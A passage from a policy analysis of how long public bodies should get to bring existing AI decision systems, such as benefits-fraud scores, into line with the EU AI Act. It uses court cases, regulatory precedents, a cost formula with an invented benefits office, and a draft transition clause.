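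| System | Operator | Time from lawsuit to relief |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care hours | State agency | About 16 months; within weeks for those who sued |
| SyRI | Dutch state | 22 months |
| SafeRent tenant score | Private company | 30 months |
| Houston teacher scores | Public school district | 41 months |
| nH Predict | Private insurer in a public programme | None after 36 months |
| Workday screening tools | Private company | None after 45 months |

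The private suits are still far from over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expected the UnitedHealth case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), and in September it postponed one deadline and asked the parties to propose more extensions.

Six well-known cases can't show how long such disputes usually take, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The Arkansas patients and the Dutch campaigners won on procedure and transparency, without having to prove that any particular score was wrong. In the Workday case, Mobley has to show that a tool produced discriminatory results at many employers, and the UnitedHealth patients have to show that a company broke its contracts. Both need evidence held by the defendants. The Workday plaintiffs' largest claim is based on age, but the company says their own data contains no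 ages.

Freedom of information law can help outsiders find a faulty public system before anybody sues, but no equivalent law covers a private company like SafeRent. Even for public systems, it tends not to secure the release of the most important documents. The Dutch government kept the SyRI model secret, and Houston's teachers could not examine the algorithms that scored them because the vendor treated them as trade secrets.

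Existing law is thus a reason to think that extra time for public bodies is less dangerous than it looks, but a limited one. The Arkansas patients went without care for up to 28 months, and no court could give them back the care they missed. Relief came because Legal Aid of Arkansas took the case, and in the Netherlands because campaigners did. A grace period also means that agencies still don't have to write down how their old systems work, which is the problem that made these cases necessary.

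### Where existing laws draw the line

The AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights depends on both an organisation's ownership and its function. It applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, for almost every high-risk use. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. Other private users of high-risk systems have no such duty.

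The American examples show the gaps in this approach. A town hall in the EU that buys a tool like Workday's must do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer that buys the same tool need not. An insurer's prediction of how long a patient needs care isn't pricing, so it would probably fall under the high-risk rules only if the insurer were deciding access to a public healthcare scheme. The rules would cover a landlord's tenant score only if it qualified as a credit score. Legislators could have closed these gaps by listing more functions, and it is hard to see what the law gains by exempting private employers.

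The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, took a different approach. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, requires each party to apply its rules to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a government only has to "address" the risks, and it must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking other appropriate measures. Countries may exempt activities that protect their national security, which include some of the state's most coercive work.

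Only three parties had declared how they would address private actors under the convention by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it will apply the obligations through the AI Act and that other EU laws may contribute. The EU has therefore promised to regulate private companies mainly through a law whose requirements a bank's credit model from 2025 may never have to meet.

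The Council of Europe's AI convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The EU isn't a Council member, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members.

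If the convention takes effect before August 2030, it will apply to AI systems that public authorities already use while the AI Act still exempts those systems from its high-risk rules. But the convention's obligations are general, so the EU could probably argue that data protection law and national appeals satisfy them in the meantime.

### Which differences follow ownership

Some uses of AI warrant stricter treatment, either because the operator can take a person's money or liberty without first going to court or because the operator is the only possible source of something the person needs. The table applies these two tests to several uses under the EU's rules.

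| Use of AI | Can the operator use force? | Can the person go elsewhere? | Rights assessment for a new system? | End date for an unchanged old system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police scoring suspects | Yes | No | Yes | August 2030 |
| City scoring housing-support claims | Yes, to reclaim money | No | Yes | August 2030 |
| Insurer predicting care needs for a public scheme | No | Not in time | Probably | Unclear |
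| Bank scoring loans | No | Yes, unless lenders share a score | Yes | None |
| Town hall ranking job applicants | No | Yes, unless employers share a tool | Yes | Probably August 2030 |
| Private employer ranking job applicants | No | Yes, unless employers share a tool | No | None |

Almost every AI system that can lead to an arrest, a deportation or a seized tax refund belongs to a government or to a contractor working for one. Government use of these coercive systems does carry higher stakes than private use of AI, even though some private companies are careless.

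Being the only provider is less closely tied to public ownership, because a dominant private supplier can come close to it and many public services have private competitors. Poverty and scale have almost no link to ownership. The last two rows of the table are the clearest sign that the EU has used ownership as a stand-in for something else, since the applicants face the same risk but the law treats them differently. A government's duty to explain itself could justify the town hall's assessment, but it can't explain why the private employer's old tool never has to comply.

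The EU's end date rightly covers police and benefits systems, but also a lot of ordinary office software that is no more dangerous than a company's. It may miss contractors, who can have as much power over a claimant as the office that hired them. Legislators could close that gap by adding "or on behalf of" to Article 111.

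## Working out how long a grace period should be

Each extra month that legislators give old systems to comply exposes people to errors that the rules would have prevented, but a shorter deadline makes the compliance work more hurried and expensive. A short calculation can compare these effects if someone is willing to estimate both.

### The formula

Let T be the length of the grace period in months. The best T makes this total as small as possible:

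h × T + C(T)

Here h is the harm that compliance would avert each month:

h = decisions per month × reduction in the error rate × loss per error

The harm from a grace period grows steadily with its length. The cost of complying falls quickly at first and then levels off, because an office that has had time to run an ordinary tender gains little from another year. A grace period should therefore end when another month would add at least as much harm as it would save in compliance costs.

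Economists have good reasons to expect C(T) to fall as T grows. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, points out in its *Comments for the Record* that organisations with a longer "runway" can spread out staff training and new practices, and that an extra six or 12 months might sometimes cut costs with little loss of benefit. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models emissions caps and finds that forcing companies to adjust in a single period sharply raised their costs, which subsidies only partly offset. That finding is loose support, though, because an energy system is very different from a benefits model.

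The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has estimated how the cost of complying with a rule falls as the grace period gets longer. FDA's *Food Labeling* analyzes a proposal to require a nutrition box on the front of food packets. Large manufacturers would have three years to comply and small ones four, at a cost of $333 million a year. Allowing one year less would raise the cost to $460 million a year, and allowing one year more would lower it to $290 million. Moving from the shortest deadlines to the proposed ones would therefore save $127 million a year, while adding another year would save $43 million, only about 15% of which comes from paying later. With more time, more companies could combine the new label with a redesign they had already planned. The FDA also assumed that changing a recipe costs 1.5 times as much when the deadline is two years or less.

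### An invented benefits office

All the figures for this office are invented. Its old AI model flags 4,000 claims a month, and staff wrongly suspend payment on 6% of them. If the office complied with the law, the rate would fall to 2%, which is 160 fewer wrongful suspensions a month. Each wrongful suspension costs the claimant €900 on average, counting benefit that the office never pays back, borrowing costs and time spent on an appeal. So h is 160 × €900, or €144,000 a month.

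| Grace period | Harm while people wait | Cost of complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €0.86m | €1.20m | €2.06m |
| 12 months | €1.73m | €0.80m | €2.53m |
| 24 months | €3.46m | €0.60m | €4.06m |
| 32 months | €4.61m | €0.58m | €5.19m |

Six months is the best of the four grace periods, even though the office pays twice as much to comply as it would over 24 months. The last row matches the 32 months that the EU gives public bodies for old systems such as benefits models, and it costs two and a half times as much as the first row.

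The result depends heavily on the loss per error. Suppose the model's mistakes only trigger a letter asking for a document, and each mistake costs the claimant €50. Then h is €8,000, the totals are about €1.25m, €0.90m, €0.79m and €0.84m, and a 24-month grace period is best.

Legislators only need to know whether the loss is above or below a threshold, not its exact size. The FDA used a similar method because it couldn't measure the benefits of its nutrition box. It divided the yearly cost by the number of packets sold and found that the box would pay for itself if it was worth about a fifth of a cent each time a shopper saw it. The thresholds for the benefits office are as follows.

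| Extension | Compliance cost saved per extra month | Worth granting if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 12 months | €66,667 | €417 |
| From 12 to 24 months | €16,667 | €104 |
| From 24 to 32 months | €2,500 | €16 |

Few wrongful suspensions of a benefit can cost the recipient less than €16. At a loss of €900 each, a 32-month grace period is the best choice only if compliance would prevent fewer than three of them a month.

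The best length depends on scale as much as severity. A small town with the same model, error rates and compliance costs might flag 100 claims a month. Its h would be only €3,600, so 24 months would be best. That is an uncomfortable result, since each claimant in the town runs the same risk as one in the city. The result changes if 40 such towns use one supplier's product and the supplier does most of the compliance work once. Together the towns flag 4,000 claims a month, and if the shared work costs what it cost the big office, six months is best again. Legislators should therefore do the calculation for each product, where they can, and not for each buyer.

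### Protecting people or switching off in the meantime

The office could add a temporary check while it works on full compliance, for example by having a caseworker phone the claimant before suspending a payment. Suppose this check costs €20,000 a month and cuts the excess error rate from 4 percentage points to 1.5. The remaining 60 avoidable errors a month would cost €54,000, so each month of waiting would cost €74,000 in total instead of €144,000.

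| Grace period | Total without the check | Total with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €2.06m | €1.64m |
| 12 months | €2.53m | €1.69m |
| 24 months | €4.06m | €2.38m |
| 32 months | €5.19m | €2.95m |

Six and 12 months now differ in cost by only €44,000, far less than the likely error in any of the estimates, so a legislator could reasonably pick 12 months to give the office a calmer year. But the check doesn't justify 32 months, which still costs about €1.3 million more than 12. The check prevents 100 errors a month for €20,000, so it is worth having only if an error costs more than €200. In the €50 case, the office would do better to skip the check and spend the money on the permanent repair.

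The office can also switch the model off until it complies. This is better than leaving it on only if the extra manual work and delays cost less than the harm the model causes each month. Suppose screening by hand takes €80,000 a month in staff time, slower payments cost claimants €30,000, and caseworkers make no more mistakes than the repaired model would. Switching off then costs €110,000 a month, which is better than running the model without safeguards but worse than running it with the phone calls.

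If switching off the model cost another office only €10,000 a month, because the model was a minor convenience, that office should switch it off at once and then take its time over the repair. With the model off, a 24-month repair costs €0.84m in total, against €1.26m for a six-month one. The office needs a long repair schedule but not a grace period, because nobody is exposed to the old model while the engineers work.

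### Delays that American regulators have costed

Regulators seldom publish a calculation like this for AI, but American agencies have done so for other rules. In August 2025 the FDA proposed giving food companies 30 more months to start keeping records that let inspectors trace contaminated food (*Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, 2025). It compared three lengths of delay over a 20-year period.

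| Delay | Benefits lost | Compliance costs saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $876m | $578m | $298m |
| 2.5 years | $1,188m | $775m | $413m |
| 3 years | $1,286m | $849m | $437m |

On these central estimates, every delay cost more than it saved, and longer delays were worse. The FDA proposed one anyway because tracing depends on records from companies throughout the supply chain, so if many missed the original date, the others' records would be much less useful. Its economists had assumed that every company would comply on time, and they noted in a footnote that the true loss from a delay would be smaller if some were late.

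The benefits of a delay sometimes exceed its costs. In 2018 the FDA gave food companies about 18 more months to change their nutrition labels. It expected the delay to save companies $1.0 billion, leaving a net gain of $0.1 billion after subtracting the benefits that consumers lost (*Food Labeling*, 2018). Slightly different assumptions could easily erase that gain.

The closest comparison for public bodies is a 2024 rule that requires American state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible to disabled people. The US Department of Justice estimated the rule's yearly benefits and costs under several timetables. "Large" governments here are those with populations of 50,000 or more.

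| Time to comply | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year for everyone | $5.85bn | $3.68bn | $2.17bn |
| 2 years if large, 3 if small | $5.03bn | $3.51bn | $1.51bn |
| 3 years if large, 4 if small | $4.51bn | $3.25bn | $1.26bn |

The shortest timetable had the highest net benefit, but the department chose the middle one, mainly because small governments had limited budgets and few technical staff. The department's estimates overstate the advantage of moving faster because they assume the work costs the same at any speed. They should have included some extra cost for rushing to meet the one-year deadline.

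The department then moved the dates back by a year, four days before the first one. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the Department of Justice counted $2.775 billion in savings over ten years. About $1.04 billion of that comes from paying the set-up costs a year later. The rest appears because the ten-year count includes one less year of running costs. None of the savings come from the work getting cheaper, so this method would show a saving from delaying any costly rule. The department was "unable to quantify" what disabled people would lose, although in its own 2024 figures the benefits were about $520 million a year lower under the longer timetable.

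Its better argument was that many governments wouldn't have been ready, so some of the projected benefits would not have arrived on time. The evidence was mostly letters from universities, school districts and an office that represents small organisations, which don't show how many governments were behind. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN, 2026) replied that public bodies had known for over a decade that web standards might come, and that two or three years was adequate notice. Both could be right, because a government can have fair warning and still not be ready. In that case, the delay makes sense only if the extra year changes what the government does.

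One school association also worried that districts in a hurry would comply on paper without fixing their websites. A similar problem could change the result for the invented benefits office. If a rushed six-month job left its error rate at 3% instead of 2%, the extra errors would cost claimants €36,000 a month. The six-month option starts €464,000 ahead of the 12-month option, and the extra errors would cancel that lead in about 13 months. A longer deadline is worth more if it makes the work better as well as cheaper.

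### Where public and private operators differ

The formula has no term for who owns the system, so ownership can matter only by changing one of the numbers, and it can change them in both directions.

The loss per error is often higher in government, because someone wrongly refused a benefit can't apply to a competitor. Suppose a bank also makes 160 avoidable errors a month, but a wrongly rejected borrower finds another loan and loses only €300. With the same compliance costs, the best grace period is 12 months for the bank and six for the office. This justifies a shorter deadline for public bodies, but only for uses such as benefits or policing.

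Public bodies probably pay more to comply quickly, because budgets and tenders slow them down. If complying in six months cost the office more than about €1.66 million, rather than €1.2 million, 12 months would become its best choice too. A 32-month period would be best only if complying cost more than €4.32 million in six months, €3.46 million in 12 months and €1.73 million in 24 months. An office that has to replace its core payment system might face costs that high, but one that has to test a scoring product and write better letters wouldn't.

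The chance of being ready on time is harder to fit in, because the formula so far assumes that everybody meets the deadline. Let r(T) be the chance that the office is ready after T months and K the cost of missing the date. The total becomes:

h × T + C(T) + (1 − r(T)) × K

Suppose an office that misses the deadline must switch its model off for another six months at €110,000 a month, so K is €660,000, and its chance of being ready is 40% after six months and 80% after 12. With the phone calls in place, a six-month grace period now costs €2.04m and a 12-month one €1.82m, so 12 months is clearly better. For a private firm with the same costs but a 95% chance of being ready after six months and 99% after 12, six months is still slightly better, at €1.68m against €1.69m. Without the phone calls, six months remains best even for the slow office (€2.46m against €2.66m), because the extra harm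 to claimants over 12 months outweighs the lower risk of a shutdown.

| Difference | Which way it moves the deadline for public bodies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loss per error | Earlier | The person has no alternative, or the state can take money or liberty |
| Higher cost of hurrying | Later | The work involves tenders or old core systems |
| Lower chance of being ready | Later | The office is short of staff, and people have some protection while it finishes |

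The argument for giving governments longer therefore depends on the downsides of hurrying and on how likely they are to be ready when the longer period ends. A small town can make a stronger case on both points than a tax ministry can.

### Costs missing from the calculation

Some harm can't be sensibly priced. An average of €900 per person might cover 159 people who lose a few hundred euros each and one who is evicted, and no later payment can restore that person's home or the months spent without it. Legislators can raise the average to reflect such cases, but it is more honest to treat them as a limit on the grace period. If an error can put somebody in detention or out of their home, the office should have a working protection from the first day, regardless of the total.

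The total also doesn't show who bears each cost. The office bears the €1.2 million, while claimants bear the €144,000 a month, so an office that considered only its own budget would choose the longest period on offer. A euro matters more to somebody living on benefits than to the average taxpayer. If legislators counted claimants' losses double, the threshold for extending the deadline from six to 12 months would fall from €417 to about €208 per error.

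For a rule meant to protect claimants, the full €900 is the better figure, even though part of it may not be a loss to society. If €600 of it is benefit that the office wrongly keeps, that money moves from the claimant to the treasury, and only the other €300 is a loss to the country as a whole. Counting only the €300 would make twelve months the best grace period, but it would credit the state with money it had no right to, much as the Australian government once counted unlawful debts among its savings.

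Compliance also has running costs, which a delay avoids. If the office must pay reviewers €30,000 a month once it complies, the net cost of waiting drops to €114,000 a month, which still favours six months. If the running costs exceeded the harm averted, no grace period would be long enough, and the sensible response would be to change the rule.

The model's benefit mainly affects the decision to switch it off. In the invented example, if the model also catches €200,000 a month in real overpayments that caseworkers would miss, switching it off costs €310,000 a month and is no longer worth considering. The office keeps that benefit during the repair, so it doesn't justify a slow repair, and it affects the deadline only if the repaired model would catch less.

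The error rate is the hardest number to find. Few offices know how often their old model leads to wrong decisions, partly because a grace period postpones the duty to test it. The office in the example could estimate its rate by drawing 500 flagged claims at random and checking each one properly. If 30 turned out to be wrongful suspensions, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 8%. Assuming that compliance would lower the rate to 2%, six months is a better choice than 12 if the current rate is above about 3.9%. At an hour per claim, three caseworkers could finish the check in about a month.

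## Ways to give agencies time while protecting the people affected

In the hypothetical benefits office, phoning claimants before suspending a payment made a 12-month grace period almost as good as a six-month one, but 32 months was too long even with the calls. Besides setting an end date, legislators who want to give agencies time can therefore decide which duties to delay, which systems qualify, who may request an extension and what an agency loses if it misses the deadline. Governments have already tried most of these options in other laws, especially the EU's rules on police data and the US rules on accessible public websites.

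### Cheap duties first

Legislators can set earlier deadlines for duties that take less work. From the day the rules start, an agency would list its system publicly, tell applicants that the system scores them, have a caseworker check the facts before anyone loses money, and offer a quick review of decisions. These duties need staff time but hardly any engineering. Within months, the agency would also test the model and assess whom it could harm. It would have longer to rebuild the software.

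Where someone's income is at stake, these early duties should require a check without the claimant having to ask. When the US Department of Justice gave state and local governments another year to make their websites accessible, it accepted that a disabled person might meanwhile have to ask for a readable copy of a document and wait. Safeguards offered only on request cost agencies little because few people use them. If a quarter of the claimants whom the invented office wrongly suspends ask for a review, and reviewers correct every case, the office would fix 60 of its 240 mistakes a month, all after the payments had stopped. Its phone calls prevented 100 mistakes before any payments stopped.

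An office can also technically meet these duties by sending a letter that explains nothing or having a reviewer approve each score in seconds. Legislators can make such cursory reviews harder to get away with by requiring the office to publish how often its reviewers overrule the model. If 6% of an office's flags are wrong and its reviewers have never overruled one, its managers will have trouble explaining why the reviewers didn't correct those errors.

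British police forces had a version of this split inside a single duty. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which covers police use of personal data, requires police systems to log who collects, changes, looks up, shares or deletes a record, and the reason for each look-up or disclosure. Such logs can show, for example, that an officer has been reading an ex-partner's file. Britain copied the duty into a 2018 law, but *Schedule 20 Transitional Provision etc* (2018) exempted systems from before 6 May 2016 "if and to the extent that" full logging would take disproportionate effort, so a system that could record the time of a look-up but not the reason still had to record the time.

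This seems to have worked for the easier parts. By 2023, forces had adapted many of their core systems to meet most of the logging rules, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023). Some of their off-the-shelf products still couldn't record why an officer opened a file or who received the data.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Britain dropped the duty to record a reason in August 2025, nine months before the exemption for old systems was due to end, so those systems never had to comply with it. The Home Office had argued that reasons were the hardest item to automate and that investigators of police misconduct rarely used them. The department may have been right, since a dishonest officer can type a false reason, and the log still records the date, time and, where possible, the user's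 name. But when legislators postpone one duty on its own, it is easy to abolish later, because the bodies that would have to pay for it are still lobbying and nobody has yet benefited from it. A law that postpones only the duty to rebuild AI systems carries the same risk.

### An early cut-off for old systems

A grace period for old systems does less damage if agencies can't add new systems that qualify. The police directive allowed extra time only for systems set up before 6 May 2016, one day after it entered into force and two years before national laws had to apply it. Police forces therefore couldn't gain extra time by rushing purchases through before those laws applied. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an Annex III system counts as old if it went into use before 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force.

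The early cut-off was hard on some buyers. A police force ordering software in 2017 had to ask for logs before its own country had passed the law requiring them, but it could do so because the directive listed the operations to record. A town buying a benefits model in 2025 couldn't have ordered one that passed the European accuracy tests, because nobody had written them. An early cut-off is therefore fair for duties the law spells out, such as notice and human review, but harsh for duties that depend on unwritten standards.

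Agencies can get round a cut-off date by calling a new system an update or a pilot. American immigration officers did something close to this when they launched new tools during a year meant for repairing old ones. Legislators can respond by treating any pilot that affects real people as a deployment, as Canada does, and by giving the extra time to a specific version rather than a product name. They would also have to drop the EU's rule that lets later copies of an unchanged design share the first copy's date. But a small town that wanted the product its neighbour already had would then have to wait for a compliant version, and might keep using something worse in the meantime.

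### Extensions for one named system

The police directive let member states give old systems until 6 May 2023 to start keeping full logs, and 12 had granted this extra time by July 2022 (European Commission, 2022). A state that needed longer had to show that the 2023 date would cause serious difficulties for a particular system, tell the Commission why, and justify the new date. The new date could be no later than 6 May 2026.

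Denmark and Britain both used the later date, but in very different ways. Britain had left the EU by then and no longer had to follow the directive's limits. The Danish terms are in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om logningskrav for retshåndhævende myndigheders automatiske databehandlingssystemer*.

| | Denmark | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Date for old police systems in general | 6 May 2023 | 6 May 2026 |
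| Who got until May 2026 | Eight systems, listed by name | Any system from before 6 May 2016 for which full logging took disproportionate effort |
| Who decided that a system qualified | The government, in a published order | Each police body, for its own systems |

The Danish list includes important systems, such as the police's case-handling system (POLSAS) and the system for fines and costs. So granting extra time one system at a time doesn't guarantee that few people are affected, but it does let a journalist or defence lawyer look up which systems are late. Some of the names, such as CODIS 2014 and Sirene 2, look like particular versions, which would make it harder to pass the extra time on to a successor.

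A day before the exemption was due to expire, the British government extended it by three years, from 2023 to 2026. The Home Office gave sensible reasons for extending it for the small local systems that lagged most. Police forces expected to replace these systems within a few years, so upgrading them first would have wasted money. Without an extension, officers would also have had to write the missing details on paper. But the exemption was not limited to small systems due for replacement.

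The Home Office also wrote that 12 EU states had postponed the same duty to May 2026, and concluded that the extension was unlikely to endanger the EU's recognition of British police data protection. The Commission's report gives May 2023 for those 12 states. A consultation might have exposed the error, but there wasn't one. The Home Office's economic note, *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023), compared only doing nothing with extending the exemption for everyone by three years, although Denmark's approach was an obvious third option. The note put no figure on either of the two options it compared and left the monitoring to the department's own data policy unit.

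Some police forces may also have kept relying on the extended exemption after it ended by law on 6 May 2026. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, told police bodies in its November 2025 guidance *Who must keep logs?* that if they missed the date, they must be able to justify why complying would take disproportionate effort. That was the test for the exemption, so a force could easily read the guidance as allowing it to continue. The regulations require no public review, so it is hard to find out how many forces were late.

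Other countries have also been slow to apply the directive. EDRi's *Evaluation of EU's Law Enforcement Directive shows implementation still fragmented and insufficient* (May 2026) presented a study of five member states eight years after the directive began to apply. EDRi commissioned the study, and the finding concerns the directive as a whole, so it is only weak evidence about logs.

Granting extensions to named agencies takes up supervisors' time. In 2022 about half of Europe's data protection authorities had between one and four full-time staff for police matters, and 16 told the Commission that they lacked resources. In January 2026 EDPB (2026) still described the money and staff of most authorities as insufficient. If 300 towns asked for more time and each request took two days to read, reading them all would take almost three people a full year. Legislators can reduce this work by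 letting a supplier apply once for a version that many towns use. They should also have unanswered requests count as refused, because otherwise a backlog at the supervisor would give every applicant an extension.

No law can make an extension final, since the next parliament can change the date. But legislators can close applications for extensions well before the deadline, which stops agencies from waiting to see whether enough others are late. Legislators can also refuse extensions to any office that hasn't put the early safeguards in place.

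### Milestones and switching off

The British exemption set no interim deadlines between 2023 and 2026, so a police force that did nothing for three years would have been in the same legal position as one that had replaced most of its software. With dated milestones, the law would treat the two differently. If the model is also switched off automatically when an agency misses a milestone, the supervisor doesn't have to choose to punish a fellow public body, which regulators of public polluters sometimes avoid doing.

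Governments respond to prompt enforcement. Member states had until May 2018 to write the police directive into national law, and in July 2018 the Commission opened cases against 19 that had missed the deadline. Most then passed their laws, and the Commission closed most of the cases in 2019. Spain passed its law only after the EU's Court of Justice ordered it in February 2021 to pay a lump sum and a continuing penalty. However, passing a law is much easier than changing software, and the Commission found in 2022 that some of the new laws left out parts of the logging duty, such as recording the reason for a look-up.

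Switching off a system that misses a deadline could stop a vital service. A benefits office can keep paying claims without its model, but an early milestone should require it to write down and rehearse how it would do so. Switching off a tool that helps doctors find tumours may hurt more people than running it with a document missing. In that case, a supervisor outside the agency could allow the tool to run for a short, fixed time and publish the reason. The exception has to stay narrow, because agencies will say that every system is vital.

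An office can also meet a milestone with paperwork alone, such as an impact assessment that it finishes on time and learns nothing from. Better milestones are results that somebody can check, such as the number of wrong decisions in a random sample of 500. Officials can still falsify the count, but another official can repeat it using the same cases.

### Later dates for small bodies, earlier dates for dangerous uses

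The American website rule gives governments with fewer than 50,000 residents a year longer than larger ones. Population is a good measure because a council can't manipulate it as easily as its headcount or budget. Oddly, special districts, which are public bodies with a single job such as supplying water, count as small however many people they serve.

Since the department's one-year extension, the deadlines are 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for the rest. Neither date has arrived, so nobody knows yet whether staggered deadlines work better than a single one. One weakness of the extension is that it also gave a year to every large city, including those that were ready, although much of the pressure came on behalf of small governments. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office wanted small governments to be exempted or given later dates, and had asked in 2023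 for four or five years.

The 2024 rule already offered a narrower form of relief. A public body can decline work that would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter its service, if its head considers all the available resources and writes down the reasons. The National Federation of the Blind argued that this already protected bodies that couldn't comply. The department replied that writing such statements and defending lawsuits would take time away from fixing websites. The concern about lawsuits is fair, but the one about statements is weak, because only the bodies that needed relief would have had to write them, and they would have shown the public who was late and why.

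The rule may also change during the extra year. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, the department signalled it would review the accessibility requirements further. As with the British police logs, a body that waits may have less to do than one that started on time.

An agency's size doesn't indicate how dangerous its AI is, so legislators can base the deadlines for safeguards on danger and consider size only when setting deadlines for the expensive work. The table shows one version, with grace periods loosely based on the hypothetical benefits office.

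| Use of the AI system | Large or national body | Small body |
|---|---|---|
| Can lead to arrest, seized money or loss of something only the state provides | Human check at once, full rules after 12 months | Human check at once, full rules after 24 months |
| Other high-risk uses | Notice at once, full rules after 24 months | Notice at once, full rules after 32 months |

Agencies have a reason to argue that their systems fall outside any category of dangerous uses, as Homeland Security did with nearly half of the systems it had to consider. A law can make this harder by looking at the decision the person faces, regardless of how much of it the official attributes to the software. It can also make an agency publish its reasons before a downgrade takes effect. Most usefully, it can keep the lighter duties in force after a downgrade, because an agency gains much less by relabelling a system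 that still needs a public entry, a notice and a human check. This creates some pointless paperwork for tools that really are harmless.

### Shared work for small bodies

Some governments that complained about the website rule had asked for more technical help. The department instead extended the deadline and pointed to the webinars and guides it had already published. One association had surveyed 60 of its members and found that many school districts would probably have to hire staff, which the guides and the extra year don't provide.

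Waiting could make compliance cheaper if the tools improve. The department had expected software to take over more of the repair work, but judged in April 2026 that generative AI couldn't yet do it reliably at scale. A welfare office can't count on the same savings, since it needs documents from its supplier and people to check decisions.

Templates are the cheapest way to help agencies. The Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (November 2025) reported that police bodies sometimes find impact assessments burdensome, partly because they struggle to tell which projects count as high risk. The member states wanted a uniform method and asked for guidance on doing one assessment that would satisfy both the police directive and the AI Act. They also noted that the two laws' logging rules overlap. A police force that built proper logs for 2026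 may therefore have already done part of the work the AI Act requires. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the detailed European standard for AI logging was still a draft, open for comments until 20 August 2026.

A template can make empty answers easier to write, so it should require numbers wherever possible. Somebody has to produce those numbers. Suppose 100 towns use the same benefits model, and a shared testing team spends an hour checking each of 20 flagged claims per town. That takes 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. The 2,000 claims would be enough to estimate an error rate of about 6% to within roughly one percentage point. Twenty claims are too few to measure one town's rate, but enough to show when the model is failing badly there, for example because the town's records are in a different format.

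Contract terms are the third form of help. The police systems that couldn't log a reason were often standard products, which a single force had little power to change. A national set of terms could oblige suppliers to hand over test results and training records, keep usable logs and adapt the product when the law changes. Suppliers would have more reason to agree, because refusing could lose them 100 customers instead of one. They will pass some of the cost on in their prices. They could also stop selling to the public sector, so the terms should start with new contracts and renewals and leave a little time for bargaining.

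Governments often promise agencies help with compliance but don't pay for it. Legislators could delay the deadline until the help arrives, as the Commission first proposed for the AI Act's high-risk rules. But a ministry that saved money by delivering the help late would then also give its own offices more time to comply. A better rule would postpone only the expensive duties, only for small bodies, and only until a fixed final date. Safeguards that need no outside help would still start on time.

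### An end date for everyone

All the measures so far assume that the grace period eventually ends. The police directive set a final deadline for every old system, whether or not the user was a government department. The Commission reads the directive as covering private bodies that the law gives special police powers. British guidance extends the logging duty to organisations that process data for the police. The AI Act's end date, by contrast, may not cover a company that decides benefit claims for a city, and it doesn't apply to banks.

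An end date set far enough ahead can still let private owners use what they have already paid for. A seven-year contract signed on the day the AI Act entered into force runs out in August 2031, so an end date of December 2031 would let even that buyer use the product for the full contract. Owners might lobby for another delay as the date approached, but they would have to do so in public, and the supervisor would by then have a list of the systems concerned.

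### A transition clause for the welfare office

The clause below would replace the AI Act's present terms for old benefits systems. It assumes that legislators adopt it by 1 June 2027.

1. This clause covers any AI system that helps decide benefit claims and that a public authority, or a company working for one, was using on 1 June 2027. A system installed later, or moved to a new purpose or group of claimants, must meet the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027.
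2. From 2 December 2027 the office lists the system's name, version and supplier on its website. It tells every applicant about the score and the main facts behind it. Before anyone stops or cuts a payment, a caseworker contacts the claimant and checks those facts. A claimant who objects keeps the payment until a second caseworker has decided.
3. By 2 March 2028 the office checks 500 randomly chosen decisions that followed a high-risk score, or all of them if there were fewer, and publishes how many were wrong. If more than one in ten was wrong, caseworkers stop using the score until a new sample is below that level.
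4. By 2 June 2028 the office publishes an impact assessment, a manual fallback and a repair plan with dates and a budget.
5. By 2 December 2028 the office and its supplier meet all the high-risk rules. Authorities with fewer than 50,000 residents have until 2 December 2029.
6. An office with the 2028 date may ask the supervisor once for up to 12 more months, for one version of one system. It must apply by 2 June 2028 and have completed points 2 to 4. The supervisor publishes its decision and reasons by 2 September 2028. If it publishes nothing, the answer is no.
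7. An office that misses a date in points 2 to 5 stops using the score the next day and decides claims by hand until it has caught up. The supervisor may allow one delay of 90 days if stopping would put people in greater danger, and must publish why.
8. Correcting a known error doesn't shorten the office's time.
9. An office that decides its system isn't high-risk publishes its reasons 30 days beforehand and still follows point 2.
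10. The ministry provides a template, standard contract terms and a testing team by 1 February 2028. If it is late, authorities with fewer than 50,000 residents get the same number of extra days for points 4 and 5, but never beyond 2 August 2030.

On the invented figures, 12 months under this clause would cost a large office and its claimants about a third as much as the present 32 months without the phone calls. The one-in-ten limit is a judgement. It would easily have stopped Michigan's MiDAS but would let the invented office, at 6%, continue with the calls.

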